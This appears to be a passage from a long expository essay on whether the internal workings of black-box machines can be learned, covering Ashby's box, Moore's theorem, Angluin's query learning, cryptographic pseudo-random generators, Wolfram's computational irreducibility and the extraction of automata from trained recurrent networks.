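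### The box with two switches

Von Foerster argued that such machines cannot be analysed, and his evidence was a small aluminium box Ashby had built, with two switches and two lamps. The switches have four possible settings, and the lamps can show four patterns. When someone flips a switch, the lamps may change, but not in any obvious way.

Ashby gave the box to some graduate students and asked them to figure out how it worked by the next morning. Von Foerster, who kept late hours, found them filling in tables and told them to forget it. They said they almost had it. At six in the morning they were still there, "pale and green". Ashby then told them there were 10¹²⁶ possibilities, and they relaxed.

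Von Foerster concluded that nobody could find out how the machine worked. Ranulph Glanville, a design professor who wrote often about black boxes, agreed. He says in *Personal Wonder* that a non-trivial machine has too many possibilities for anyone to examine.

### Counting the tables

Suppose a machine has n states, m inputs and p outputs. Its table has a cell for each combination of state and input, which makes nm cells. Each cell contains one of n next states and one of p outputs, so there are np ways to fill it. Since we can fill each cell independently, the number of possible tables is

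(np)ⁿᵐ.

A machine with one state has no memory, and the formula gives pᵐ. With four inputs and four outputs, this is 4⁴ = 256. With four states as well, it is 16¹⁶ = 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The lamp's table is one of 256 possible tables of its size, and the three-state machine's is one of 6⁹, or about ten million. (The number of different behaviours is smaller, since renaming the states changes the table but not what the machine does.)

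Nizami also gets 256 for a machine with one binary input, one binary state and one binary output. He says that a second binary input would raise this to 4,096, but the formula gives 65,536, because two binary inputs have four combinations. His figure would be right for a machine with a single input that can take three values.

In the same notation, von Foerster's formula is pⁿᵐ. It counts the ways to assign outputs but not the ways to assign next states. It would be the right formula if we already knew the transition function, for example because the machine always goes through its states in a fixed order. The table compares the two formulas with the numbers he gave for machines with four inputs and four outputs.

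| States | Output tables only | Complete tables | Von Foerster's figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| 4 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 10¹²⁶ |
| 24 | 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ | 2.0 × 10¹⁹⁰ | 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ |
| 256 | 3.2 × 10⁶¹⁶ | 3.5 × 10³⁰⁸² | about 10⁶²⁰ |

Von Foerster chose 24 states because there are 24 ways to rearrange four letters, and 256 because there are 256 memoryless machines of this size. He thought that a machine of this size could not have more than 256 states. He was mistaken because he left out the transitions. Two states can give the same outputs and still lead to different states. A lamp that flashes on every tenth pull needs ten states, and in nine of them it stays dark whatever the input. Von Foerster's rule would allow only four states for a machine with two inputs and two outputs.

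Three of von Foerster's figures fit his own formula, the last one loosely. His figure for Ashby's box, 10¹²⁶, is far too large for four states on either formula. Fischer and Cretu calculate that if each state could have any of the 256 output rules, 52 states would come closest to giving that figure. Telephone exchanges of the time used a rotary switch with 52 positions, and Ashby had used rotary switches of this general type in an earlier machine. Fischer and Cretu therefore suggest that the box may have had 52 states and that von Foerster misremembered. This is a guess from a single number, and they chose not to check it by opening the box, out of respect for its maker and later keepers.

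### Can anyone analyse a small box?

Von Foerster supported his claim with a calculation about the machine with 24 states. He said that even a computer checking one possible machine every microsecond would not have finished in the time since the world began. The arithmetic is right, but nobody has to check the possibilities one at a time, because each output rules out every table that would have produced a different one. Ashby's textbook illustrates this with an exercise on how many objects a person can distinguish with twenty yes-or-no questions. The answer is 2²⁰, about a million. If each observation of a box with four possible outputs cut the remaining tables to a quarter, 32 observations would be enough to pick one table out of 2⁶⁴.

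Real experiments are less efficient than that, but still feasible. Suppose a box has four inputs, four outputs, at most four states, and a button that returns it to its starting state. We can treat any two machines of this size that behave differently as one machine with eight states, so by Moore's argument about splitting states into groups, some sequence of at most seven inputs will make the two machines' outputs differ. An experimenter who tries every sequence of seven inputs, pressing the button before each sequence, will therefore have enough information to predict all later outputs. There are 4⁷ = 16,384 such sequences, containing 114,688 inputs in total. At one input per second this would take about 32 hours, so Ashby's students could not have done it by hand in a night, but a computer connected to the box could.

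A box without such a button is harder to study, though not hopeless. Ashby pointed out that an experimenter may be unable to return a box to some of its states. An animal that has learned something, for instance, does not easily go back to being naive. If the box passes through such a state, she may never find out how else it would have behaved there. But she doesn't need to know this to predict what the box will do next, since it will never be in that state again.

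Fischer and Cretu built their own version of the box around a rotary switch with 52 positions. (They also built a smaller one with 26.) Flipping either of the two input switches moves the rotary switch forward one position. Fischer and Cretu gave each position its own rule, which they picked at random, for which lamps light up at which switch settings. They found the result as unpredictable as the original. To predict it completely, they say, an experimenter would need almost 422 bits of information: 416 for the rules and about 6 for the present position.

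That is little information, since the lamps show two bits after every flip. Suppose an experimenter knows how the box works but not which rules it contains, and flips one switch at a time. Every flip changes whether the two switches agree and moves the box forward one position. Because 52 is even, the switches either always agree at a given position or always disagree there. Each position therefore has only two possible settings, and reversing both switches turns one into the other.

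She can therefore make 52 flips, using each switch an odd number of times, and then repeat them. At each step of the second round, both switches are set opposite to how they were in the first. After 104 flips she has seen everything that single flips can ever make the box do. At one flip every five seconds, this takes less than nine minutes, even though there were about 10¹²⁵ possible sets of rules.

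The students did not have this advantage. According to von Foerster, Ashby told them to find out how the machine worked. If they did not know how many states it had or how it moved between them, the night's work may well have been hopeless. In that case, they were stuck because they did not know the design, not because there were too many possibilities. *Learning the Ashby Box* (Cretu, 2019) describes building a simple device to observe and control machines of this type.

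### Moore's theorem on unknown machines

Von Foerster also believed that the problem was unsolvable in principle, and he was right about this if the number of states has no limit. Moore had proved in 1956 that, for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same outputs, but a further experiment could tell the two apart. This holds even if the experimenter has several copies of the machine.

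The proof builds the other machine from k + 1 copies of the original's table, where k is the number of steps in the experiment. Each step takes the new machine to the next copy, in the state the original would have entered, until it reaches the last copy and stays there. The outputs match the original's in the first k copies and differ in the last, so the new machine behaves like the original for k steps and differently afterwards. If the original has n states, the new one has n(k + 1). Somebody who has watched a two-state lamp for a thousand steps therefore has not ruled out a lamp with 2,002 states that stops working at the next pull.

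Glanville says that however long a non-trivial machine has matched our model of it, it may still do something else, and we can't know whether it will. The same is true of machines that look trivial. Von Foerster could identify his letter machine in four trials only because he assumed it was trivial. If he had allowed for internal states, the four trials would have shown only what the machine did those four times. An observer who can't see inside a machine can't establish that it is trivial, so the distinction gives her no reason to trust some machines and not others.

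The other machine in Moore's proof has to count every step of the experiment, so it needs more states as the experiment gets longer. If the observer knows that the machine she is testing has at most N states, a long enough experiment rules out all such alternative machines. She can't learn this limit from the inputs and outputs, but she might learn it from the device's size or a list of its parts. Without knowing the limit, she can still prefer the simplest machine that fits, but by Moore's theorem she needs something other than the experiment to justify that preference.

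### Learning a machine by asking questions

Trying every sequence up to a certain length soon becomes impractical. In *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), the computer scientist Dana Angluin gave a much faster method. It requires a teacher who can answer two kinds of query:

- A membership query asks how the machine responds to a particular input sequence from its starting state. (Angluin's machines either accept or reject a sequence, hence the name. For a transducer, the answer is its output.)
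- An equivalence query asks whether a proposed table is correct. If it isn't, the teacher supplies an input sequence for which the table gives the wrong output.

The learner can't see the states, so she describes each one by a sequence of inputs that leads to it. She decides whether two sequences lead to different states by comparing what the machine does after each. Suppose she is learning the three-state machine, which starts in A, and that her first tests are the single inputs x, y and z.

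| Inputs sent first | Output if x comes next | Output if y comes next | Output if z comes next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| z, z | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| z, z, z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows are all different, so the machine must have at least three states. The fourth row is the same as the first, so she guesses that three z's bring the machine back to where it started. She also tests where x and y lead from each of the three states, and in all six cases she gets the outputs in the first row. She now has a complete table, which is the correct one with different names for the states. This took 30 membership queries, none longer than four inputs. The teacher confirms the table.

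If the table had been wrong, she would have learned from the teacher's counterexample that two sequences she had treated as leading to the same state lead to different ones. The learner finds at least one new state from each counterexample, so she needs at most n equivalence queries for a machine with n states. The number of membership queries grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of inputs and the length of the longest counterexample. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire later showed that a learner who cannot reset the machine can use homing experiments instead. Other researchers have used Angluin's method to extract automata from neural networks.

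Anyone with access to a black box can answer a membership query by running the box. But answering an equivalence query can mean confirming that a table is correct, which requires a teacher who already knows the machine. Someone with an unfamiliar device has no such teacher, so she can only test her table on more sequences and hope that any mistake shows up.

### The combination lock

This hope is sometimes unrealistic. For example, an electronic lock might have two buttons, 0 and 1, and open whenever the last 40 presses match its code. It outputs 1 when it opens and 0 otherwise. It needs only 40 states, to track how many digits of the code it has matched so far.

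There are 2⁴⁰ possible codes, or about 1.1 trillion. Until somebody enters the right one, the lock behaves exactly like a box that does nothing. Each press can rule out at most one code, the one spelled out by the last 40 presses. So even an experimenter who knows the device is a lock of this design may need more than a trillion presses to open it, which would take about 35 years at a thousand presses per second.

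Here, then, von Foerster's pessimism is justified, even with a known limit on the number of states. But his explanation was that there are too many possibilities, and the lock has far fewer of them than Fischer and Cretu's box. The box has about 10¹²⁵ possible sets of rules, and 104 flips can settle how it will behave, because each flip reveals something new. The lock has about 10¹² possible codes, and nearly every press reveals almost nothing. What matters is how much each output can teach the observer. (The lock is an extreme case, because its output hardly ever varies. Cryptographers have also designed functions whose outputs vary constantly and which seem just as hard to learn.)

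Angluin's method relies entirely on the equivalence query to find a sequence that opens the lock. The learner would propose a machine that always outputs 0, and the teacher would reply with a sequence that opens it. The learner could then work out the full table in a few thousand membership queries, but without the teacher's sequence she would have no idea where to look.

Somebody who can read the lock's table needs no tests at all. Forty rows give her the code, one digit per row.

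### What a test can rule out

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a device ever outputs 1 when it should not. She tries a million random 40-digit sequences and sees only 0s. If the device is a lock of this design, her chance of opening it was less than one in a million, so she should be almost exactly as unsure as before about whether there is a code.

She can still learn something from her tests about how often the device goes wrong. If it failed on at least one random sequence in a thousand, the chance that it would pass k independent tests would be at most 0.999ᵏ, which falls to 1% after about 4,600 tests. After a million, she can be confident that failures on random sequences are very rare. That is enough for many purposes, since a customer who presses buttons at random is very unlikely to see the lock open.

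The calculation from the million tests holds only if they are a random sample of the inputs the device will actually receive. The tests are therefore not enough when somebody else chooses the inputs. A burglar who has learned the code will not press buttons at random, so the tests don't show what will happen when he arrives. They are also not enough if the device later works under different conditions, because inputs that were rare in the tests may be common there.

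More tests would not help much, since doubling their number would only raise a one-in-a-million chance to two in a million. The engineer would learn more from other kinds of information, such as a limit on the number of states that is too low for a 40-digit lock, or a look inside the device. She could also ask who built it and whether they had any reason to put a code in it.

### Stimulus and response

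Psychologists also argued about internal states. Behaviourists wanted to explain what people and animals do by linking observable stimuli to observable responses. If a person is at all like a finite-state machine, this looks like a mistake, because such a machine's response depends on its internal state as well as on the stimulus.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes thought that it was not a mistake. In *Stimulus-Response Theory of Finite Automata* (1969), he proved that for any connected finite automaton there is a stimulus-response model that, in the long run, comes to match it exactly. (An automaton here is a machine as defined earlier, but without a separate output function.)

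In such a model, a stimulus may become linked to a response when an experimenter rewards that response. Suppose each reward forms the right link with probability c, and links last once formed. After k rewards, the chance that the link is still missing is (1 − c)ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero. If c is 0.2, this chance is about 1% after twenty rewards. Suppes took the stimulus to be the automaton's present state together with its input, and the response to be its next state. Each link then corresponds to one cell of the transition function, and the model learns the cells one by one.

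The computer scientist Michael Arbib (*Memory Limitations of Stimulus-Response Models*, 1969), the philosopher R. J. Nelson (*Behaviorism, Finite Automata and Stimulus Response Theory*, 1975) and the psychologist David Kieras (*Finite Automata and S-R Models*, 1976) all raised objections. Their arguments differ, but all concern what Suppes has to count as a stimulus. Behaviourists usually used the word for something an experimenter could observe, but an automaton's internal state need not be observable.

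The lamp gives Suppes no trouble, because its light shows its state and can serve as an observable stimulus.

The three-state machine is harder for him. Its last output does not show its state, since z gives 0 from every state. Adding the last hundred inputs and outputs to the stimulus does not help. If the machine has received an x and then a long series of z's, the last hundred inputs are all z and the last hundred outputs are all 0, whether there have been 100 z's or 101. But the machine is in a different state in each case, and x or y can produce different outputs. The same problem arises with any fixed length, so no set of links from recent observable events to responses can match this machine. The model has to treat the state itself as a stimulus.

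Suppes did something like this in *From Behaviorism to Neobehaviorism* (1975), where he defended a version of the theory that allows unobserved internal stimuli and responses. This protects the theorem but gives up much of what had made behaviourism distinctive, because unobserved responses that each become part of the next stimulus serve as internal states. One could reply that the theory still explains how these states arise, through the same learning process that links observable events, whereas a table of δ does not.

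Even so, the learning process needs someone to reward the right response at each step. The experimenter can do this when the response is a visible action, but she can't see whether a move from one hidden state to another was right. In the three-state machine, she may have to wait through any number of z's before she sees an output that helps her tell.

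## Known rules whose consequences are too costly to compute

The combination lock's code is hard to find because almost every press produces the same output. Other machines produce enough output to determine their state completely, but nobody knows how to compute the state from that output in a reasonable time. An observer who knows the rules of such a machine and has seen enough of its output can still be unable to predict the next one.

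### Two machines that fail to hide their state

A shift register is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step it outputs the bit at one end, moves the others along one place, and fills the gap with a new bit computed from the old ones. Take a register with four cells and the rule

s(t+4) = s(t+1) + s(t) modulo 2,

so that the new bit is 1 if exactly one of the bits three and four places earlier was 1. Starting from 0001, it outputs 000100110101111 and then repeats.

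This looks a little like coin tosses. Eight of the fifteen bits are 1, and every group of four successive bits except 0000 occurs exactly once per cycle. But an observer who knows the rule can predict the rest from just four successive bits, because those bits are the contents of the four cells.

Suppose she knows only that there are four cells. The rule could then be any of the form

s(t+4) = a·s(t+3) + b·s(t+2) + c·s(t+1) + d·s(t) modulo 2,

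where a, b, c and d are each 0 or 1. If the first eight bits are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the fifth shows that a = 0, the sixth that b = 0 and the seventh that c = 1. The eighth shows that a + d = 1, so d = 1, and she has the rule.

The Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, from the 1960s, does this for a register of any length, using twice as many bits as there are cells. A register with a thousand cells has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules of this form, but 2,000 bits and a few million simple operations are enough to predict everything it will do. This is possible because each bit gives a linear equation, and computers solve linear equations quickly.

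In *A Simple Unpredictable Pseudo-Random Number Generator*, Blum, Blum and Shub (1986) describe another machine whose output reveals its state, though less obviously. It does long division by a fixed number P. Its state is the current remainder r, its output is the next digit of r/P, and its next state is the remainder when 10r is divided by P. With P = 503 and a first remainder of 1, the digits repeat only after 502 steps.

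Someone who doesn't know P can recover it from six digits in the middle of this sequence, 433399. She computes a standard series of fractions that approximate 0.433399 more and more closely: 1/2, 3/7, 10/23, 13/30, 218/503. The first to match all six digits is 218/503, so P is 503 and the remainder was 218. She can then extend the sequence in both directions. In general, she needs at most about twice as many digits as P has.

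She may still be unable to tell how long the machine has been running. To find how many steps the machine took from remainder 1 to remainder 218, she has to solve a discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer when P is large. This doesn't affect prediction, because she needs only the remainder for that.

### Squaring and keeping the last bit

The generator that Blum and colleagues proposed as unpredictable, now usually called Blum-Blum-Shub, is hardly more complicated. It uses a number N that is the product of two different primes, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The state x is a number below N. At each step the machine outputs the last binary digit of x (0 if x is even, 1 if it is odd) and replaces x with the remainder when x² is divided by N. The starting state must be the remainder of some square divided by N and share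 no factor with N.

With N = 7 × 11 = 77 and a starting state of 4, the machine does the following.

| State | Output | Square of the state | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 16 | 0 | 256 = 3 × 77 + 25 | 25 |
| 25 | 1 | 625 = 8 × 77 + 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 1 | 81 = 77 + 4 | 4 |

This small version has only 15 states, and anyone who lists them finds that the output either repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 or is always 1. Three bits of output are therefore enough to predict the rest.

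Now suppose N has 600 digits. There are about N/4 states. If each output bit rules out roughly half of the remaining states, about 2,000 bits would be enough to identify the state. But an observer can't check 10⁵⁹⁹ states one by one. The bounds on homing experiments cover only the number of inputs and outputs, not the computation needed to work out the state from them, and a method whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is useless when there are this many.

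She also cannot wait for the machine to repeat itself. Blum and colleagues show how to choose primes and starting states so that the states don't repeat for about N/8 steps. Even when N is only 23 × 47 = 1,081, they don't repeat for 110 steps.

### Next-bit unpredictability

People used to judge such generators mainly by statistical tests, for example whether 0s and 1s were about equally common. The shift register does well on that test. Cook points out in *A cryptographically secure random number generator* that a generator can have excellent statistics and still be unsuitable for cryptography.

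In the early 1980s Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali, building on work by Adi Shamir, asked for something stronger. Let n be the length of N in digits. A generator is next-bit unpredictable if, for every guessing method that runs in a time polynomial in n, and for every fixed power t,

P(the guess equals the next bit) ≤ ½ + 1/nᵗ

once n is large enough. The guesser may know the rule, N and all the earlier outputs, and may toss coins. She does not know the state or the factors of N. (The definition also allows for a small share of unlucky choices of N.)

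Andrew Yao proved that no efficient method can guess a generator's next bit noticeably better than chance exactly when no efficient statistical test can tell its output from coin tosses. A method for guessing the next bit is itself a test, because it would be right more than half the time on the generator's output and half the time on coin tosses. Conversely, suppose some test can tell them apart. If one replaces the bits in a stretch of the generator's output with coin tosses one at a time, the test's average result must change at some point, and one can use the test to guess the bit there.

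### Why the next bit is hard to guess

Blum and colleagues proved that Blum-Blum-Shub is unpredictable if it is hard to decide whether a given number x is a square modulo N. A quick calculation, the Jacobi symbol, rules out half of all candidates. Half of the remaining numbers are squares, and nobody knows an efficient way to tell which without knowing the factors of N.

The proof shows that anyone who could guess the generator's bits could solve this problem. The proof starts with the bit before the observed ones. Suppose N = 77 and we want to know whether 73 is a square modulo N.

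1. Square it. The result is 16, because 73 is −4 in this arithmetic.
2. Run the generator forward from 16. This takes no secret knowledge and gives the bits 0, 1, 1, 0.
3. Ask the guesser which bit came before these. The right answer is 0.
4. The state before 16 must have been a square whose own square is 16. The Jacobi symbol leaves two candidates, 73 and 77 − 73 = 4. Since N is odd, one candidate is always odd and the other even. The earlier bit was 0, so the earlier state was the even one, and 73 is not a square.

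A method that guesses the generator's earlier bits correctly even slightly more than half the time would give an efficient and reliable test for squares. The product of x and the square of a random number is a square exactly when x is, so the test can combine the guesses for many such products.

Yao's theorem implies that if no efficient method can guess the previous bit better than chance, none can guess the next bit better than chance either. Under that condition, no efficient test can tell the output from coin tosses, and a method for guessing the next bit would be such a test.

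All this depends on an unproved assumption. In a note added to the paper, Blum and colleagues say that, because of later work by Werner Alexi and others, it is enough to assume that factoring N is hard. That assumption is more familiar but also unproved, and in 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor efficiently. The theorem also concerns what happens as N grows, so by itself it doesn't guarantee that any particular N is safe. Cook, who admits to using "lots of weasel words", says that recovering the starting state is impractical but not impossible.

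Whether an output is predictable depends on the predictor. Macleod, Pokrovskii and Rachinskii (2009), in *Universal Relationships in Measures of Unpredictability*, define a sequence's unpredictability as the long-run share of mistakes that the best predictor in a given class would make. A program can predict the binary digits of π perfectly by generating them, but every finite-state machine will keep making mistakes because the calculation needs unlimited memory.

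### Entailed but not available

What someone can work out about a large Blum-Blum-Shub machine depends on which facts she has, if factoring is hard.

| What she knows besides N | What she can compute efficiently |
| --- | --- |
| The outputs so far | No better than a guess about the next or previous bit |
| The present state | Every later state and output |
| The present state and the factors of N | Earlier states too, and the state any number of steps away |

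Like the lamp, the machine in the middle row never loses information about its past, since every state has exactly one predecessor. Computing that predecessor is easy with the factors of N but infeasible without them. To go back from 16 when N = 7 × 11, one finds the square root of 16 that is itself a square, first modulo 7 and then modulo 11. The root is 4 in both cases, so the previous state was 4.

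The first row is a problem for Hempel's defence of the symmetry thesis. He argued that anybody who had the premises of a deductive explanation beforehand could have derived the event. After a few thousand outputs, the observer will normally have such premises, because the rule, N and the earlier bits entail the next bit. But she can't find the derivation, so it is true that she "could have derived" the bit only if we ignore how long that would take.

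Seeing the next bit doesn't let her explain it either. When the three-state machine outputs a 1 after an x, the observer can read the state off the table. Here, the new bit is only another clue to a state she can't compute. If the machine's owner later reveals the starting state, she can check it by squaring, which can take far less computation than finding it herself. She then has a complete explanation of thousands of bits, none of which she could predict.

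Knowing δ and λ exactly and observing as much output as one likes does not guarantee prediction, even when the machine is deterministic. A designer can publish the rules and rely on the hidden state alone to prevent prediction. Ordinary devices that were not designed this way may still be predictable, as the shift register illustrates.

### Predicting unknown machines from examples

Cryptography also limits what an observer can do when she doesn't know the table. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, considered a learner who sees input sequences of a fixed length, each labelled according to whether an unknown automaton accepts it, and must then classify new sequences. They proved that any efficient method that did even slightly better than guessing for every automaton of moderate size could also be used to break the RSA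 cryptosystem, recognise squares and factor numbers like N.

The argument starts from public-key encryption, in which anybody can encode a message but only the holder of a private key can decode it. An eavesdropper can make as many examples of decoding as she likes by choosing messages and encoding them herself. If she could learn from these examples how to decode new messages, the system would be insecure. In a secure system, therefore, decoding is a function that nobody can efficiently learn from examples.

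The rest of the proof makes this function simple enough for an automaton:

- The learner only has to find the last bit of the message. Alexi and others had shown that guessing this bit with a small edge is as hard as decoding the whole message.
- Each example includes the coded number together with its repeated squares. Somebody with the private key then only has to multiply some of these together, which a logical formula of moderate size can do.
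- Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth had shown that a method for learning automata would also give one for learning such formulas.

The private key provides a short description of the right answer, but the learner would take too long to find it. A cleverer notation would not help, because she may already express her conclusions in any form that she can evaluate efficiently. She also has enough information, unlike in the case of the lock.

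The result assumes that the learner's examples arrive at random and that she can't choose them. If she can choose inputs, Angluin's method learns any finite automaton efficiently, as long as somebody corrects her wrong tables. Kearns and Valiant note that random examples can replace these corrections, but only if she is content to be right on most sequences of the kind she has seen. By that standard, a table for the lock that always outputs 0 would pass if the presses were random. So being able to choose inputs can make a problem easy that would otherwise be as hard as breaking a code.

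The result is also about the worst case. Kearns and Valiant chose hard automata and hard examples, and they rule out a method that works on every finite automaton, whatever the examples. A learner could easily handle the lamp or the three-state machine.

### When the state is known too

Now suppose the observer knows the machine's rules and exact state, the machine takes no inputs, and she wants to know what it will be doing a million steps from now. She can run a copy, but unless the copy is faster than the machine, she won't have her prediction before the event happens.

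In Blum-Blum-Shub, someone who knows the factors of N can replace a million squarings with a much shorter calculation. For N = 77, the factors show that only the remainder of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ on division by 30 matters, and that remainder is 16. Starting from 4, the state after a million steps is therefore the remainder of 4¹⁶ on division by 77, which takes four squarings to compute and equals 4. Blum and colleagues proved that anybody who could both jump to any step and say when the states repeat could factor N. They left open whether jumping alone would be enough. Someone who knows the rule but not the factors may therefore have to run the machine step by step.

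In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut to predicting what they will do. Israeli and Goldenfeld explain in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that no algorithm can find the state of such a system after a million steps faster than by working through all million.

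Wolfram's main examples were elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that hold 0 or 1, and every cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Rule 110 gives 0 for the combinations 111, 100 and 000, and 1 for the other five. Starting from a single 1, it produces 11, then 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001.

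### What is proved and what is conjectured

Wolfram sorted these automata into four classes. Those in class 1 settle down, and those in class 2 become periodic or nested. Class 3 automata look random, and class 4 automata mix randomness with regular structures. He conjectured from computer experiments that most automata in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible.

Very little of this has been proved. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of only one elementary rule that anybody had proved irreducible, rule 110. The proof shows that rule 110 is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. A method that always found its distant rows almost instantly, without computing the rows between, would therefore speed up every computation enormously, and computer scientists have known since the 1960s that some computations cannot be sped up that much.

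This is weaker than Wolfram's slogan. It doesn't rule out modest savings, and one can always save some steps by tabulating what each short block of cells does over several steps and looking up the answer. It also concerns the hardest starting rows. A row of 0s stays a row of 0s under rule 110, so anyone can predict it any number of steps ahead. Universality also requires an unlimited row, so the proof doesn't directly cover a machine with a fixed number of states.

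A complicated pattern is not good evidence of irreducibility either. Rule 150 sets each cell to the sum, modulo 2, of itself and its two neighbours, and the result can look very intricate. But the rule is linear, like the shift register's, and a cell's value after 1,024 steps is just the sum, modulo 2, of the starting values of that cell and the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right.

### Asking for less detail

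Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether an observer could predict these automata by giving up some detail. They coarse-grain the row by grouping its cells into blocks of N and giving each block a single value, and they look only at every Nth step. This works if a block's new value depends only on the old values of that block and its two neighbours. Then coarse-graining the row and applying the coarse rule once gives the same result as running the original rule for N steps and then coarse-graining.

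Rule 146 is a class 3 automaton that gives 1 only for the neighbourhoods 111, 100 and 001. Its cells can be grouped into blocks of three, with a block counting as 1 if all its cells are 1 and as 0 otherwise. Under rule 146, three neighbouring 1s can come only from five neighbouring 1s one step earlier, five only from seven, and seven only from nine. So a block is 1 after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were 1 at the start. The blocks therefore follow rule 128, a class 1 automaton in which stretches of 1s shrink steadily from both ends. An observer can use rule 128 to predict what happens to long stretches of 1s without tracking the irregular activity between them.

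Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all 256 rules and found a coarse-grained version for 240. They could not tell whether they had failed on the other 16, which include rule 30, for a deep reason or for lack of computing power.

Many of the 240 coarse versions are no simpler than the originals. One for rule 110 reduces the 64 possible blocks of six cells to 63 values, which saves almost nothing. Rule 110 also has a fully predictable coarse version, but it is trivial. It counts a block of five cells as 1 only when the block shows the pattern 01010, which can never arise under rule 110, so every block is 0 from the first coarse step on. *Prediction* (2010) describes rule 110 as becoming "relatively simple and predictable" when coarse-grained, which makes this result sound more useful than it is. The case of rule 146 is more interesting, but nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and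 Goldenfeld showed that a proof of irreducibility doesn't rule out every kind of prediction, but they haven't shown that the predictions still possible will be useful.

*Prediction* mentions the roughly 10²⁵ molecules of air in an office. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule beyond a few collisions, but the reading on a wall thermometer is very predictable.

Coarse-graining does not make the output of Blum-Blum-Shub more predictable than coin tosses. The observer can predict that about half of the next million bits will be 1, but she could predict the same proportion of heads in a million tosses. If the assumption about squares holds, she can predict any efficiently testable property of the output only as well as she could for coin tosses.

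### Wolfram on trained networks

Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, later applied irreducibility to neural networks. He wanted to know why trained networks are so hard to understand, and built much simpler systems that can also learn. (The book edition appeared in 2025.)

In one example, each cell in a grid follows either rule 4 or rule 146. Wolfram wanted a pattern that would survive for exactly 50 steps, so he changed one randomly chosen cell's rule at a time and kept every change that did not make the result worse. This procedure easily found a solution. Different random changes led to different solutions, most of which showed no recognisable mechanism. A person can solve the problem neatly by putting a single rule 146 cell in the right place, but the procedure normally misses this solution. With a related grid and 50,000 changes, Wolfram got a system that came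 close to computing a simple mathematical function, again without any visible method.

He concludes that training picks out complicated computations that happen to give the right results, rather than building structured mechanisms. Because of irreducibility, he says, we can find pockets where a simpler description works but can't expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does. In a short, favourable notice, Bernstein (2026) thinks that learning in animals and people might also consist of sampling many computations and refining the useful ones.

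The experiments support the claim that training can succeed without producing a mechanism people recognise, but they don't show that irreducibility is the reason. Wolfram has no proof that his trained grids are irreducible, and rule 150 shows that this can't safely be inferred from how they look. Surviving for exactly 50 steps is an arbitrary goal with no structure for a mechanism to reflect, so the results may not carry over to networks trained on tasks that do have structure. Erasmus and colleagues, who hold that an explanation is still an explanation however complex it is, could object that a full trace of the calculation already explains the output. Wolfram would probably answer that he means an explanation short enough for a person to follow.

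Irreducibility is also much less of an obstacle to predicting a network than to understanding it. A network like the ones Wolfram trained has a fixed number of layers, so an observer who has the weights and the input can calculate the output as quickly as the network does. But each calculation covers only one input. If the network takes 64 binary inputs, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, too many for the observer to run them all to find out whether any produces a particular output. For that she needs a description of the network that covers many inputs at once, and Wolfram doubts that such descriptions exist except for limited parts of a network's behavior.

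## Experiments with networks trained on known machines

Wolfram's doubt that trained networks have short descriptions is hard to test on a network whose task nobody fully understands. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a network on the behaviour of a small machine they chose. They then know the machine's table, its state at every step and every weight in the network, so they can check whether the network contains anything like the machine.

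The experimenters want a description of the network that is shorter than its list of weights. The obvious candidate is the table of the machine it was trained on.

### Extracting a table by asking questions

Researchers have tried to turn recurrent networks into automata since the 1990s. A recurrent network's state is a list of numbers. The early methods divided the possible lists into regions and treated each region as one state of the automaton. Dividing each number's range in two produces 2⁵⁰ regions for a list of 50 numbers.

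Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used Angluin's method instead, with the network as the teacher. Running the network answers the membership queries. Weiss and colleagues approximated the equivalence queries as follows:

1. Treat the network's whole state space as one region, and build a rough automaton from it.
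2. Compare this automaton with the table that Angluin's method proposes.
3. If they disagree about a sequence, run the network on it.
4. If the proposed table was wrong, return the sequence as a counterexample. If the rough automaton was wrong, split one of its regions and start again.

Every counterexample found this way is genuine. But when the two automata finally agree, they may both be wrong about the network.

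Weiss and colleagues trained one network on each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages whose automata have at most five states. Their method recovered all seven automata in under two seconds each. For 36 of 54 networks trained on randomly generated automata, it recovered the exact automaton used to produce the training data. Given 1,000 seconds on the same kind of network, the older method often produced over 60,000 states without finishing.

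One network was trained to recognise balanced parentheses, in which every opening bracket has its own closing bracket. It made no mistakes on about 44,600 training sequences. Each table that Angluin's method proposed was correct up to some depth of nesting, and each counterexample extended the next table by one level. The method then found an unbalanced sequence that the network wrongly accepted, although random testing had never found one.

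Another network learned to recognise simple email addresses, and classified all of its 40,000 training sequences and 2,000 test sequences correctly. Within seconds, the extraction found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random testing found no mistakes in 400 seconds. The extraction never produced a usable table for this network either, and its last proposal had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training data.

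This is a milder version of the combination lock problem. The network's mistakes were rare among random sequences, so testing it from outside was a poor way to find them. Looking at its activations showed where to search. The email network also shows that a network can match a simple machine on every test its trainers thought of without having a simple table itself.

### Forcing a network to have few states

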